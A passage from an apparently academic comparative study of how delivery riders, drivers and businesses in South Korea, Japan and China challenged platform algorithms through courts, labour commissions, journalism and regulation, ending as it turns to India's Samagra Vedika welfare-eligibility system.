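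The older descriptions are still in use alongside the newer ones. The 2026 union handbook includes a letter against automated decisions, and the prosecutors' case about wages contains a complaint about opacity. Samples of Italian news from January 2021 and February 2026 would mainly reflect which court or prosecutor had just acted. The first might suggest that Italians worry about biased algorithms, and the second that they worry about poverty pay.

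Riders themselves have also made a more familiar demand, for employment contracts. According to Zazoom's *Milano Rider di nuovo in corteo contro Glovo* (2026), a group marched through Milan again to ask for them on 30 September 2026, nine days after Crepaldi refused to order Glovo to hire the riders.

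## South Korea and Japan: whether an app can be an employer

In Milan, an exploitation case ended with the judge leaving the question of whether workers were employees to the labour courts. In South Korea and Japan, workers usually raised that question first, and usually took it to a labour commission, a public tribunal that can rule on disputes such as an unfair dismissal or a company's refusal to negotiate with a union.

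South Korea and Japan each have two legal definitions of a worker. Labour standards law, which covers matters such as minimum conditions and working hours, uses the narrower one. Union law uses the broader one, so people may have the right to bargain collectively without counting as employees under labour standards law.

### Tada: one driver and a chain of companies

Tada was a South Korean service that let people hire an 11-seat van with a driver through an app. Socar, a car rental company, supplied the vans. VCNC, a software firm Socar had bought, built the app. Under an agreement with Socar, VCNC also recruited customers and handled payments, according to the law firm Daeryun Law. Staffing firms supplied many of the drivers, who worked as freelancers.

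The first public dispute over Tada was about competition with taxis. The service started in October 2018, and the taxi industry called it an "illegal call taxi". Prosecutors agreed and charged the heads of Socar and VCNC with breaking passenger transport law. The Supreme Court confirmed their acquittals in June 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Verdict That Rang the Alarm"... Tada Acquitted, Could It Change Startup Disputes?* By then parliament had changed the law and the original service had closed.

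The drivers' own complaint began in July 2019, when VCNC told about 70 of them that it was ending their contracts because it needed fewer vans (Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Rules "Tada Drivers Should Be Considered Workers"*). One of them, who had signed his contract only two months earlier, complained of unfair dismissal. The Central Labour Commission ruled in his favour and named Socar as his employer.

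Socar asked the courts to cancel that decision. It won in July 2022 (Asia Business Daily, *Court Rules "Tada Drivers Are Not Workers"*) but lost on appeal in December 2023. On 25 July 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the appeal ruling, the first time it had recognised a platform worker as an employee under the Labour Standards Act (Jeong and Kim, 2024, in *S. Korea*).

To decide whether someone is an employee, Korean courts look at how the person actually works, whatever the contract calls them, and ask whether a company directs the work to a significant extent. The Supreme Court kept this test for platforms but said judges should also consider that a platform has little need to sign contracts with individual workers, and that an algorithm or several companies together may manage the work.

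This mattered because the driver had no supervisor from Socar. The app assigned him passengers and showed him where to go. He had little say over his hours or where he waited, couldn't find his own customers or set fares, and was paid by the hour. VCNC managed all this on Socar's behalf, so the court treated the instructions as Socar's. Strictly speaking, the employer was therefore Socar, rather than the app it used to give orders.

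He had waited five years for this answer, and other drivers are still collecting money. In February 2026 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled partly in favour of 24 of them and held that Socar owed them allowances for the period of their unfair dismissal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules "Tada Drivers Are Workers"*.

### Bonuses as a form of control

A courier who chooses when to log on and can use several apps is harder to classify as an employee than a Tada driver, who looks much like an ordinary employee because he is paid by the hour to drive someone else's van. On 3 July 2026 the Seoul High Court applied the Tada test to a delivery rider and still found that he was an employee. Chambers' *Seoul High Court Recognizes Delivery Riders as Employees*, a commentary by a Korean law firm, calls it the first such decision for a delivery-platform rider.

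Human managers played a large part in this case. They tracked riders' locations and routes in real time, sent work rules in group chats and urged riders to log on. They sometimes cancelled a rider's orders or blocked riders from cancelling orders. The court also relied on the app's penalties and bonuses, which it considered strong enough to determine in practice when and where riders worked.

The law firm objects that a bonus isn't an order, and that the court gave too little weight to riders' freedom to choose their hours. But the difference between a bonus and a penalty can be a matter of wording. Suppose a platform pays 3,000 won for a delivery and adds 1,000 won for riders who accept every order. If it instead advertised 4,000 won and deducted 1,000 from anyone who refused an order, a refusal would cost the rider the same amount. Whether that amounts to an employer's control depends on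 how much riders need the money, and the court was entitled to consider that.

The firm's stronger objection is that the ruling might make nearly every rider an employee, because much of the reasoning rests on features that most delivery platforms share, such as setting pay unilaterally. It is unclear whether the software, without the managers, would have been enough to make the riders employees. The Supreme Court could still overturn the decision.

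### Who gets the taxi call

Taxi drivers in South Korea brought a different complaint. Kakao Mobility runs the country's dominant taxi app, which sends calls to independent taxis and to Kakao's own franchise, whose drivers pay the company fees. Independent drivers suspected that the app's algorithm was favouring the franchise.

The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, agreed in February 2023. It found that the dispatch software had at first passed over a closer independent taxi for a franchise taxi a few minutes further away. From 2020 the software instead favoured drivers who accepted a high share of the calls they were offered. This still gave franchise drivers an advantage, since they accepted most calls while independent drivers accepted only a small share, partly because the two groups received calls in different ways. The commission fined Kakao about 27 billion won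 and ordered it to stop. In May 2025 the Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and the order.

The authority alleged unfair competition. It treated the independent drivers as rival businesses rather than workers, and was concerned that Kakao would use its power over calls to take over the franchise market too. This complaint is closer to the domination frame than the error frame, because drivers depended on a rule they could not see and the software sent calls where Kakao intended. It also differs from a labour dispute, since a driver who won would get a fairer chance of a fare but no minimum wage or sick pay. However, competition law protects drivers only if the rule harms competition, so Kakao could lawfully keep a secret rule that treated all taxis alike.

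Such complaints fit a fair-dealing frame better. The harm is that a powerful company unfairly treats businesses that depend on it, and the remedy is equal treatment or compensation.

### A broader definition of employer

Refusing a call can also hurt drivers whom the law treats as workers. In South Korea, people who have been drinking often hire a substitute driver to take them home in their own car. Drivers in one court case had to work from 8:30 p.m. to 1:30 a.m. on weekdays to get priority for calls, Asia Business Daily reports. In 2024 the Supreme Court found that they were workers under union law, partly because refusing calls could disadvantage them later.

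A recognised union still needs someone to negotiate with. In January 2024, the Seoul High Court held that CJ Logistics, a parcel company, had committed an unfair labour practice by refusing to bargain with couriers whose contracts were with local agencies (Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules "Refusal to Bargain by Courier Union is Unfair Labor Practice"*).

Parliament then wrote much the same idea into union law with an amendment, often called the Yellow Envelope law, that passed in August 2025 and took effect on 10 March 2026. A company that effectively controls working conditions now counts as an employer for collective bargaining, even if it has no contract with the workers. The law also limits damages claims against people who strike. It could stop some platforms from avoiding a union by placing another company between themselves and their drivers. Workers gain a right to negotiate about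 dispatch rules, but the law doesn't guarantee that the rules will change.

### Uber Eats couriers and the right to bargain

The main case in Japan began with courier accidents. In October 2019, eighteen Uber Eats couriers founded a union "to negotiate contract terms and seek improved working conditions" (The Japan Times, 2019). The union asked Uber's Japanese companies to discuss compensation for injured couriers and, soon afterwards, pay cuts. The companies refused because they regarded the couriers as independent businesses.

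The union turned to the Tokyo Labour Relations Commission, which issued its order on 4 October 2022 (東京都労働委員会, *命令書*, 2022). According to the order, Uber's contracts stated that couriers sold a delivery service to restaurants and that Uber only provided technology to both. The order's example of where the money went starts with a customer who pays ¥1,000 for a meal and ¥280 for delivery.

| Recipient | Amount | How Uber calculated it |
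|---|---|---|
| Courier | ¥423 | A delivery fee of ¥470, less a 10% service fee |
| Restaurant | ¥670 | The customer's ¥1,280, less the courier's ¥470 and a reduced service fee of ¥140 |
| Uber | ¥187 | The two service fees, ¥47 and ¥140 |

Uber collected the money, set the delivery fee and paid it to the courier, although formally the restaurant was the one paying. The contract allowed couriers to ask for a different fee, but the commission found that none had ever received one.

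The commission weighed six factors that Japanese authorities use to decide who is a worker under union law. Three clearly supported treating the couriers as workers. The couriers were essential to the business, since they carried 99% of orders. Uber alone decided the terms. Their fees were payment for labour, because a courier could be paid even when the customer failed to appear. A fourth factor, whether couriers ran their own businesses, also supported worker status. They owned their bicycles and motorcycles but couldn't build up their own customers or hire anyone.

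The other two factors were less clear. Couriers could log on whenever and wherever they liked, but had to follow Uber's instructions once they accepted an order. They could also refuse orders. They accepted about 70% of requests when they had 60 seconds to decide, and about 40% after Uber cut the time to 30 seconds. But the app commonly logged couriers out after three refusals in a row. It also originally hid the customer's address until the courier had collected the food, when backing out was difficult.

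In a complaint about hidden power, the union said that couriers who refused two or three requests in a row were "hung out to dry", meaning that they got no offers for a while. The commission in Tokyo could not establish that this happened. But it counted the couriers' belief as evidence for their right to negotiate, because the belief made refusing harder.

The commission ordered both companies to bargain in good faith. Each also had to give the union a written admission that its refusal to bargain had been an unfair labour practice, and display it at its premises for ten days on a sheet the size of two newspaper pages. The union had asked for publication on a website. The notice had to be posted where the companies' own staff could easily see it, so couriers, who worked on the street, were unlikely to come across it.

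The order did not require Uber to change its pay, ratings or account suspensions, and it did not make couriers employees under labour standards law. Uber called it "very regrettable" and said it might seek a re-examination, according to HRM Asia's *Uber Eats delivery staff in Tokyo granted worker status*. In *일본 : 우버이츠 배달 파트너의 노동자성 인정 및 추후 과제*, an article for the Korea Labor Institute, 서 (2023) expected the conflict to continue.

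Uber has since held meetings with couriers. At the sixth, in Nagoya in April 2026, 34 couriers discussed the app, delivery requests and pay with company staff, according to a summary of a press release in Washinmura's *Uber Eats Holds First-Ever 'Delivery Partner Dialogue Session' in Nagoya* (2026). These meetings may bring couriers useful changes, but holding them doesn't mean Uber has agreed to negotiate with their union. In June 2025 a union asked the Tokyo commission to make a food delivery company negotiate. 東京都労働委員会's *最近の新規受付事件（令和７年６月）* (2025), the commission's list of new cases, does not name the company, which may or may not be Uber.

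The narrower definition of a worker relies on criteria from 1985, which the Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, called outdated in an August 2026 editorial, *主張/ＰＦ労働保護条約/ウーバー配達員らの権利守る* (2026). The newspaper wants Japan to ratify the new international convention on platform work and recognise more people as workers. Its editorial mentions hidden algorithms and unjust account closures, but as part of a case for labour rights. In January 2025, a labour ministry study group had also called for a review of what labour standards laws should do, according to *Japan Labor Issues* (2025).

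### A restaurant challenges its score

Tabelog is a Japanese website that scores restaurants out of five based on customers' reviews. In May 2019 it changed the algorithm that turns reviews into scores. Hanryumura, a company that ran a chain of Korean barbecue restaurants, said its scores fell by about 0.2 points on average because the new algorithm marked down chains. Many restaurants on Tabelog have similar scores, so a small drop can move a restaurant well down the list.

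Hanryumura sued Tabelog's operator, Kakaku.com, under Japan's competition law, the Antimonopoly Act, which prohibits the abuse of a superior bargaining position. A company does this when it uses another business's dependence to impose unfair terms on it. The company doesn't need a monopoly, as long as the other business can't realistically stop dealing with it.

In June 2022 the Tokyo District Court found such an abuse and awarded Hanryumura ¥38.4 million, but it did not order Tabelog to stop using the algorithm. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision, finding that Tabelog had a reasonable purpose in changing its scores.

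A restaurant's score has no true value that a judge could check it against. Hanryumura could show that the rule had changed and that the restaurant had lost customers, but Tabelog could reply that the old scores had been too generous to chains. The judges therefore had to decide whether Tabelog had used its power over restaurants fairly, which is a question about domination, although the remedy available was money for lost business.

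Japan has extended the idea of fair dealing to individuals. A law in force since November 2024 requires businesses that commission work from freelancers to state the terms in writing and pay on time. The Communist newspaper welcomed this as a step forward but considered it no substitute for workers' rights. The law may also not cover many couriers if a platform can show that it only introduces them to restaurants, as Uber argued in Tokyo.

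### Korean and Dutch riders under similar software

In *The “AI Mode”*, Lee (2024) compares how riders in the Netherlands and South Korea experience food delivery software. She delivered food for the Dutch platform Thuisbezorgd for a month, followed two online groups of about 300 members each, and interviewed eight riders, two union organisers and two café owners.

Baemin and Coupang Eats, two of South Korea's largest delivery platforms, have an "AI mode" in their apps that assigns orders to riders automatically. It is on by default, but riders can also use a general mode, in which they accept or decline each order. Riders get more bonuses in AI mode, but well-paid orders come bundled with what they call "shit calls", which are badly paid or far away. Some fear that if they accept these, the algorithm will learn to offer everyone less.

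Lee found three reactions among riders. Some younger riders were curious and tried to work out how to earn more from the system, sometimes on their own YouTube channels. Others, often part-timers or employees, had no strong feelings about it. The angriest were mostly self-employed men who relied on delivery work for their income.

Thuisbezorgd's software also assigns orders without letting riders decline them, but this causes much less anger because its riders are employees with an hourly wage. Chloe, an American student, told Lee that she gets paid "even if it is not very busy". A Korean rider paid per delivery loses money on every bad order, so being unable to decline orders threatens that rider's income.

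The anger is about more than money. Many full-time riders in South Korea came to delivery after failing in other work, and people use an insulting slang word for them. Lee argues that declining an order gives them some dignity, even though they know their independence is mostly an illusion. Riders who object to AI mode for this reason would still object if every order paid well.

Lee links the curiosity of younger Koreans to a wider enthusiasm for technology in Asia, which she contrasts with European and American scepticism. Her evidence gives this little support. She interviewed only three riders in South Korea, two of them men in their mid-fifties. The five in the Netherlands were all women from abroad, including two from South Korea, so they cannot represent Dutch opinion. Age, working hours and employment status explain the riders' reactions at least as well as nationality does.

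### Labour dispute or violation of rights

At first glance, Koreans and Japanese appear to see a labour or fair-dealing dispute where Europeans see a violation of rights. Tada's drivers wanted their jobs and pay, Uber's couriers in Japan wanted to negotiate, and Hanryumura wanted compensation. Drivers in Amsterdam, by contrast, demanded to know what the software had decided about them.

The contrast is partly in vocabulary. The Japanese and South Korean constitutions both guarantee workers the right to organise and bargain collectively, so a company that refuses to meet a union can be accused of violating a basic right. European courts also hear many labour disputes. Toh (2021), in *Another win for workers*, reports that Amsterdam judges described Uber's use of algorithms as a "modern relationship of authority" between employer and driver, which is close to the Korean Supreme Court's reasoning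 about Tada. The EU also has fair-dealing rules, including a 2019 regulation that requires online platforms to tell businesses the main factors behind their rankings.

The laws available to workers could explain most of the remaining difference. When the Tada driver lost his work in 2019, South Korea had no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU rule on automated decisions. Japan's data protection law still has no general equivalent. But a labour commission could hear a complaint of unfair dismissal or refusal to bargain. If the Amsterdam drivers had worked in Seoul, their lawyers would probably have argued about employment status instead of requesting their data.

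Drivers in the Netherlands and couriers in Tokyo made the same complaint in almost the same words. The Dutch union FNV told Lee that drivers who refused three rides waited longer for the next one, which felt like a punishment, though nobody knew exactly how the algorithm worked. The Tokyo couriers suspected the same thing after two or three refusals. In Japan this helped establish a right to bargain, whereas in the Netherlands opaque ride allocation led to a right to an explanation.

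Some Japanese complaints also don't fit the description of a labour dispute. In 2021 the Uber Eats Union, which usually negotiated over pay and accidents, alleged ethnic discrimination after Uber Eats suspended the accounts of special permanent residents without explanation (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan*). Most people with this status are Koreans whose families came to Japan under colonial rule.

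The comparison is also uneven because some of the strongest European language about rights came from welfare cases, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Korean and Japanese cases all concern platforms, where it is easier to argue about pay or fair terms. We can't tell from these cases what most Koreans or Japanese think, and South Koreans' optimism in the OECD survey was about government AI, not delivery apps.

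South Korea now offers a way to test how much people's complaints about automated decisions depend on the law. Since March 2024, its data protection law has let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision and refuse the decision if it seriously affects their rights or duties. If riders start using these rights against AI mode, their complaints will begin to resemble European ones, even if their opinions haven't changed.

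## China: delivery riders and the rules on algorithms

Complaints about apps mostly reached the public through courts and labour commissions in South Korea and Japan, but in China a magazine article arguably did more than any ruling. "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System" appeared on 8 September 2020 in 人物 (Renwu, or "People"), a monthly run by a state-owned publisher. It was based on six months of reporting and interviews with about 30 riders. The journal Chuang (2020), which translated the article into English, reports 3.16 million views on the social network Weibo within about two months.

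### How faster riders shorten the next deadline

Two apps, Meituan and Ele.me, dominated food delivery in China. Their software assigned orders and set a time limit for each. A former Meituan station manager told Renwu that the longest limit for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Freelance riders lost half their fee if they were even one minute late. A Meituan rider in Hunan said the company took 0.1 yuan off every order when a rider's on-time rate fell below 98%.

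Riders made up the time by breaking traffic rules. One in Shanghai rode against traffic on almost every order, which he thought saved him five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every rule would halve the number of orders he could deliver.

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls this behaviour an "inverse algorithm". She told Renwu that it makes the next deadline shorter. The platform trains its software on records of every trip. Riders who speed up to avoid a penalty produce more "short-duration data", and once everyone has become faster, the algorithm cuts the time again.

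An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a delivery takes 36 minutes for a rider who obeys every traffic rule. Riders try to arrive three minutes before the limit, in case a lift is slow, but they break traffic rules only if they have to. After each round, the system sets the next limit at the average recorded time plus one minute. If $L_n$ is the limit in round $n$ and $T_n$ is the time riders take, then

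$$T_n = \min(36,\; L_n - 3) \quad \text{and} \quad L_{n+1} = T_n + 1$$

| Round | Limit (minutes) | Time taken | Minutes saved by breaking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| 2 | 37 | 34 | 2 |
| 3 | 35 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 33 | 30 | 6 |

From the second round on, the limit falls by two minutes each time because riders keep a larger safety margin than the system adds. A rider who obeyed the law in round 3 would arrive a minute late and could lose half the fee. If nine others kept speeding, the average delivery time would rise only from 32 to 32.4 minutes, so that rider's slower trip would add less than half a minute to the next limit.

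The system in this example predicts trip times quite accurately, but it is harmful because it learns from trips that riders could complete only by breaking the law.

Nobody outside the companies could check how much of the actual fall in time limits came from this loop. Meituan and Ele.me refused to let their algorithm teams discuss the system with Renwu. The station manager also remembered Meituan telling stations to speed up in three separate notices, so managers may have cut some of the limits themselves. A Hong Kong newspaper column, *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈* (Huang, 2020), mentions a large increase in the number of riders as another cause.

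### Errors, power and pay in one article

The riders' complaints fit all three frames, although the article's title suggests domination. Some complaints were about errors. Meituan's navigation directed riders against the traffic, and one rider said it had directed him straight through a wall. In random checks called "Smiling Action", Meituan riders had five minutes to stop and upload a photograph of themselves in uniform. The system rejected some photographs that met the requirements but accepted one of a rider covering his mouth with his hand instead of a mask.

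Riders who appealed learned that customer service could not reverse the system's decision. "Our voices will never reach the top," one rider complained, in Chuang's translation. Sun told Renwu that the algorithm's biggest problem was that only one side had a say in it. She added that programmers merely carry out the platform's rules, which puts the blame on the people in charge, as Muldoon and Raekstad do.

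Riders also complained about pay, insurance and the lack of an employment contract. One rider, whom the magazine calls Shi Shen, broke his ankle in July 2019 when a van hit him during a delivery. While he was in hospital, his account disappeared because he had not worked enough hours. The account held his insurance records, so he couldn't claim for the accident, even though his station had deducted 106 yuan a month from his pay for insurance. His case could be seen as a labour dispute over an injury at work, or as an example of a company that can shut a worker out without a hearing.

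### What readers, companies and officials made of it

Some readers applied the article's title to themselves. A recommendation from another publication, shown below the original article, reads "we are all delivery riders trapped in the system". In *控制之外* ("Outside Control"), Sun, Liang and Liu (2025) think the article spread so widely because of a deep unease in Chinese society about "controlled labour". *Lightening the load* (2020), in the school pupils' newspaper 21世纪学生英文报, said that riders worked under the system's "oppression".

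Other commentators used less dramatic language. Huang's column called the riders' situation a market failure. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) discussed better platform design and government regulation, and pointed out that pedestrians were in danger too. It cited 117 traffic accidents involving couriers and food delivery in Shanghai in 2017, which killed 9 people and injured 134.

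The companies responded within a day by offering more time. Meituan gave riders eight flexible minutes and promised longer limits in bad weather. Ele.me let customers tick a box agreeing to wait another five or ten minutes, which many people criticised as passing the company's responsibility to its customers. Both companies treated the problem as time limits that were too short, and neither offered riders any say in how it set them.

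State media joined the criticism, according to Sheehan and Du's *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (2022), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The television presenter Bai Yansong asked platforms to treat workers as "people, rather than machines". The state broadcaster's finance channel said the government had been fairly lax about platforms and that some oversight was now due. In November 2020 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published a post urging companies not to make consumers "prisoners to algorithms". The phrase resembles Renwu's title but refers to consumers instead of delivery riders.

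Sheehan and Du think the timing helped. A few years earlier, when the government was championing China's technology companies, officials might have found the article too inflammatory. By late 2020 they were preparing to fine several of those companies, including Meituan. Sheehan and Du doubt anyone in government ordered the article, but it criticised an industry the government wanted to restrain.

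Police detained workers who tried to strike independently, and in February 2021 they arrested Chen Guojiang, an advocate for riders' rights. Sheehan and Du say the Chinese state has long handled social problems this way, arresting people who organise collective action while making policy to deal with the cause of the anger.

### What platforms have to do

In July 2021, seven government departments issued guidance on riders. Xinhua's official summary, *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021), says that riders should earn at least the local minimum wage, and that platforms should relax delivery times and not assess riders by the "strictest algorithm". Sheehan and Du translate the recommended alternative as a "moderate algorithm", which balances several factors. TechNode's *China vows to improve food delivery labor rights* (2021) notes that the guidance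 was not legally binding until regulations put it into effect. Investors still reacted, and Meituan lost $60 billion in market value in two days, though Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* adds that press reports also blamed the general mood about Chinese technology companies.

Binding rules on recommendation algorithms then took effect on 1 March 2022. Four government bodies issued them, according to the official Chinese text. The rules mostly concern news feeds, shopping and similar services, but one provision covers software that dispatches workers. It requires platforms to ensure that their algorithms give workers adequate pay and rest. Sheehan and Du, who read the provision in draft, call its wording vague.

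Meituan and Ele.me also had to describe their algorithms in a public registry. In its entry, Meituan says its system calculates four delivery times and shows the customer the longest. This probably gives riders more time, but if all four estimates are based on trips where riders broke traffic rules, even the longest could shrink over the years.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. In Digital Policy Alert's translation, the fine for breaching certain articles is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and it applies only in serious cases or when a company fails to correct the problem. Meituan made a profit of 2.2 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2020, or about 100,000 yuan every six minutes.

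Officials have since dealt with the feedback loop directly. In late 2024 four national bodies began a campaign against problems with platforms' algorithms. 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), a reply from Shanghai's market regulator to a member of the city's people's congress, reports that platforms now show a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. It also reports that they have removed orders that were clearly too fast, or that involved traffic violations, from the data their algorithms learn from. In the invented example, the limit would stay at 37 minutes if the system learned only from lawful trips. This requires the platform to identify which trips were lawful, and it won't detect every red light a rider runs.

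A national standard followed on 4 December 2025. It recommends that platforms assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h when they calculate delivery times, according to another of the regulator's replies, 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026). This allows at least 12 minutes for riding three kilometres, compared with about 7 at the 25 km/h limit for electric bikes. The standard is not mandatory, but Meituan, JD and Taobao said they would follow it (Cheng, 2025, *New rules for food delivery sector*).

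No national or local law sets a minimum delivery time. In Shanghai, a trade association's code asks platforms to allow at least 30 minutes for trips of up to three kilometres. In October 2019, the first rider in Renwu's article was alarmed to see a limit of 30 minutes for two kilometres, which the code would have allowed.

Some of the changes leave platforms with as much power as before. According to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026), Shanghai's platforms have moved from simple fines to scores, which the regulator presents as an improvement. Meituan scores riders on activity, service, contribution and safety, and those with low safety scores may get fewer orders or have to attend training. This gives riders a reason to obey traffic rules and may well prevent accidents, but how much work they get still depends on a score, much like the scores that counted against Glovo in Spain.

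In 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued broader rules on gig work. The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* reports that these include a minimum wage, maximum working hours enforced by the app, and collective bargaining with unions over algorithms. Companies have until 2027 to comply. Some local authorities had already moved in this direction. In December 2024, for example, authorities in Hangzhou issued rules directing the official trade union federation to help its branches take part in decisions about riders' pay, assessment and dispatch.

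### How judges decide who is an employee

Chinese labour law traditionally divides workers into employees and the self-employed. A signed employment contract usually settles the question once work has begun, but few riders have one. Tu and Wang (2025), in *In search of quasi-subordinate workers in China*, cite a survey in which only 15% of riders had signed a labour contract with a platform or an agency. Without a contract, a court looks at the facts and asks whether all five of these conditions hold:

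- The company and the worker can legally enter into an employment relationship.
- The company's work rules are lawful and apply to the worker.
- The company manages the worker.
- The worker does paid work that the company arranges.
- The work is part of the company's business.

Platforms often say that they only match customers with riders, so the last three conditions cause most of the arguments. Riders rarely win against the platform itself. China Labour Bulletin's *The Platform Economy* (2023) describes a database of 1,907 court cases compiled by a legal aid centre in Beijing. In the database's work-injury cases, courts found the platform to be the employer only about 1% of the time. In the other cases, a court could still name one of the platform's subcontractors as the employer.

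Even finding the right subcontractor can be hard. Shao Xinyin broke several bones while delivering for Ele.me in Beijing in 2019. One company ran his delivery station, another paid his wages and two more withheld his taxes. He won an arbitration case in Beijing against the company that ran the station, then went to Chongqing, where it was registered, to have his injury recognised. That claim failed, leaving him without injury insurance benefits.

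The Supreme People's Court has published guiding cases to make such decisions more consistent. They don't bind other judges, but courts should refer to them in similar disputes. Tu (2025), in *Fissured Workplace in the Digital Age*, summarises the main questions judges should ask: how freely workers choose their hours and workload, whether they have to follow the company's algorithms and disciplinary rules, how continuous the work is, and whether they can influence the price. Control by software therefore counts as evidence of employment, as it does in Spain and South Korea.

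When there is a chain of subcontractors, the guiding cases favour treating the company closest to the worker as the employer. A Chinese rider could therefore win employee status but find that the employer is a small delivery agency with no control over the algorithm. In the Tada case, Korean judges looked further up the chain.

### Between employee and contractor

In July 2021 the labour ministry and other bodies issued a policy known as Document No. 56, which created an intermediate category for workers who don't meet all the conditions for employment but whose work a company still manages. Some legal scholars had already argued for something similar. In *互联网平台用工的“类雇员”解释路径及其规范体系*, for instance, Wang Tianyu drew on the German category of "employee-like" workers, who are formally independent but rely on one company for their living.

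Workers in the new category should get a minimum wage, rest, and some involvement in decisions about algorithms. Tu considers many of these rights underdeveloped, and pay and injury insurance the most concrete. Since 2022, platforms in pilot areas have paid into an injury insurance fund for every completed order, whether or not the rider is an employee. The fund would have helped Shi Shen, whose cover depended on an account the system had deleted.

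The category's boundaries vary by province. In Shanghai, the test is whether workers have to comply with the platform's algorithms and rules. Provinces also differ on who is responsible when a platform and its delivery agency share an employer's role. Hunan holds both fully liable, while Hebei and Chongqing let the companies divide the responsibility by contract. Tu also points out that a rider's classification can depend on which moment of the work a court considers. A freelance rider waiting for an order may be free to ignore the app, but is under close control once the delivery clock starts.

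Tu and Wang tried to measure how many riders fall between the old categories of employee and independent worker. Between December 2021 and January 2022, they surveyed 7,680 freelance riders in five cities. They counted riders as economically dependent if more than half their income came from the platform, and measured the platform's control with four questions, such as whether riders could choose their orders or send someone else to deliver them. Only about 19% of riders fitted either of the old categories.

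That result partly follows from the definition, because a rider who met only some of the criteria could go into the middle group. The differences among riders are more informative. Riders who depended heavily on the platform for income worked longer hours and felt more pressure, while those under more control were less satisfied with their jobs. This suggests that control matters to riders separately from money, though 84% said they could freely choose when to log on. The platform distributed the questionnaire through its own app, so riders whose accounts had been closed could not answer, and some who did answer may have been careful about what they said.

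### Domination language, or a missing union?

These events could mean that the Chinese public objected to domination and the state answered with technical limits. Readers shared an article about people trapped in a system, and officials responded with longer deadlines and slower assumed speeds. Chinese academics can also write openly about companies' power. In *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制*, the legal scholar Tian (2022) argues that the law should limit employers' "algorithmic power" and require algorithms to be transparent and explainable. In *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) describe ride-hailing platforms as comprehensively dominating drivers' work.

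This evidence counts against the idea, suggested by Kiss and Rosa-García's survey results, that people stop minding opaque decisions once they are used to them. It is also hard to reconcile with Ehret's experiment, in which Chinese volunteers objected less to opaque algorithms than Germans did. The Chinese volunteers may have found an abstract description less upsetting than a story about riders dying in traffic.

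The state's response addressed ordinary labour issues as well as technical ones. The 2021 guidance also covered wages and insurance, and Document No. 56 is about who deserves an employee's protections. The public argument left out much of what riders were doing. China Labour Bulletin counted 10 strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019, before the article appeared. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire because the company had withheld 5,000 yuan in wages.

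Another explanation is that riders had a labour complaint all along but no independent union or free press to voice it. China Labour Bulletin says the official union has failed to organise platform workers or negotiate for them. Sun, Liang and Liu, writing in a Hong Kong journal, say that companies or the government often control unions in mainland China, and that news coverage puts social stability first, so the authorities can easily break up a strike.

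Riders have found other channels, including WeChat groups and short videos. In the same researchers' 2023 survey of 1,264 riders in Beijing, 63% belonged to at least three WeChat groups about delivery work. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers distributed the survey partly through such groups. One rider used short videos to challenge platform bosses, set up more than ten groups and organised strikes when the platform cut its rates. His protest about pay fits the labour-dispute frame, but a national magazine could write more safely about an algorithm than about how to organise a strike.

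The second explanation seems stronger for riders, who protested about pay before journalists made the algorithm famous. The first may still be right about other readers, who had no wages at stake but good reason to identify with a story about being trapped.

### What censorship hides

In March 2020, six months before its article on riders, Renwu published an interview with Ai Fen, a doctor who had shared information about the new coronavirus despite her hospital's warnings to keep quiet. The interview disappeared from the internet within hours, but readers kept sharing copies by replacing words with emojis or reversing the word order. The magazine was therefore freer to criticise Meituan's power over its riders than a public hospital's power over its doctors.

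This makes it impossible to say whether Chinese readers object to unaccountable power in general or only to the power of companies. In Australia and the Netherlands, people used the language of domination to describe the state itself. If a Chinese welfare office demanded money that people did not owe, they might say much the same, but it might not be possible to publish it.

It is also unclear how many riders want an independent union, because asking for one can lead to arrest. The strike counts don't settle this, because they cover only incidents that China Labour Bulletin could find from Hong Kong, and the global protest data rely on the same source for much of their Chinese material. A rise from 10 strikes to 45 could mean that riders had become angrier, or that more of them had started posting videos. No one outside the companies and the censors' offices can count the comments that moderators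 deleted from the discussion of Renwu's article. The surviving comments are those the authorities and Weibo allowed to stay online, and in the autumn of 2020 they were unusually willing to let people criticise a technology company.

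## India: lost benefits and delivery work

Chinese journalists could criticise a delivery company's software, but probably not a welfare office's. In India, reporters, courts and unions have challenged both, so India, like the Netherlands, can be used to compare complaints about state and company software.

### How a rickshaw puller came to own a car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana. In 2021 officials refused her a food security card because her husband, a rickshaw puller who was dying of cancer, supposedly owned a car. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera, traces the refusal to a system called Samagra Vedika.

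The card lets poor families buy rice for about one rupee a kilo, when the market price is about 40. A family qualifies if its income is below a set limit, it has no car, and none of its members has a regular job or owns a business. In 2016, Telangana began using Samagra Vedika to check whether families qualify. Posidex, a private company, had built the system for the Hyderabad police, who used it to profile people of interest. The system combines records from up to 30 government databases.

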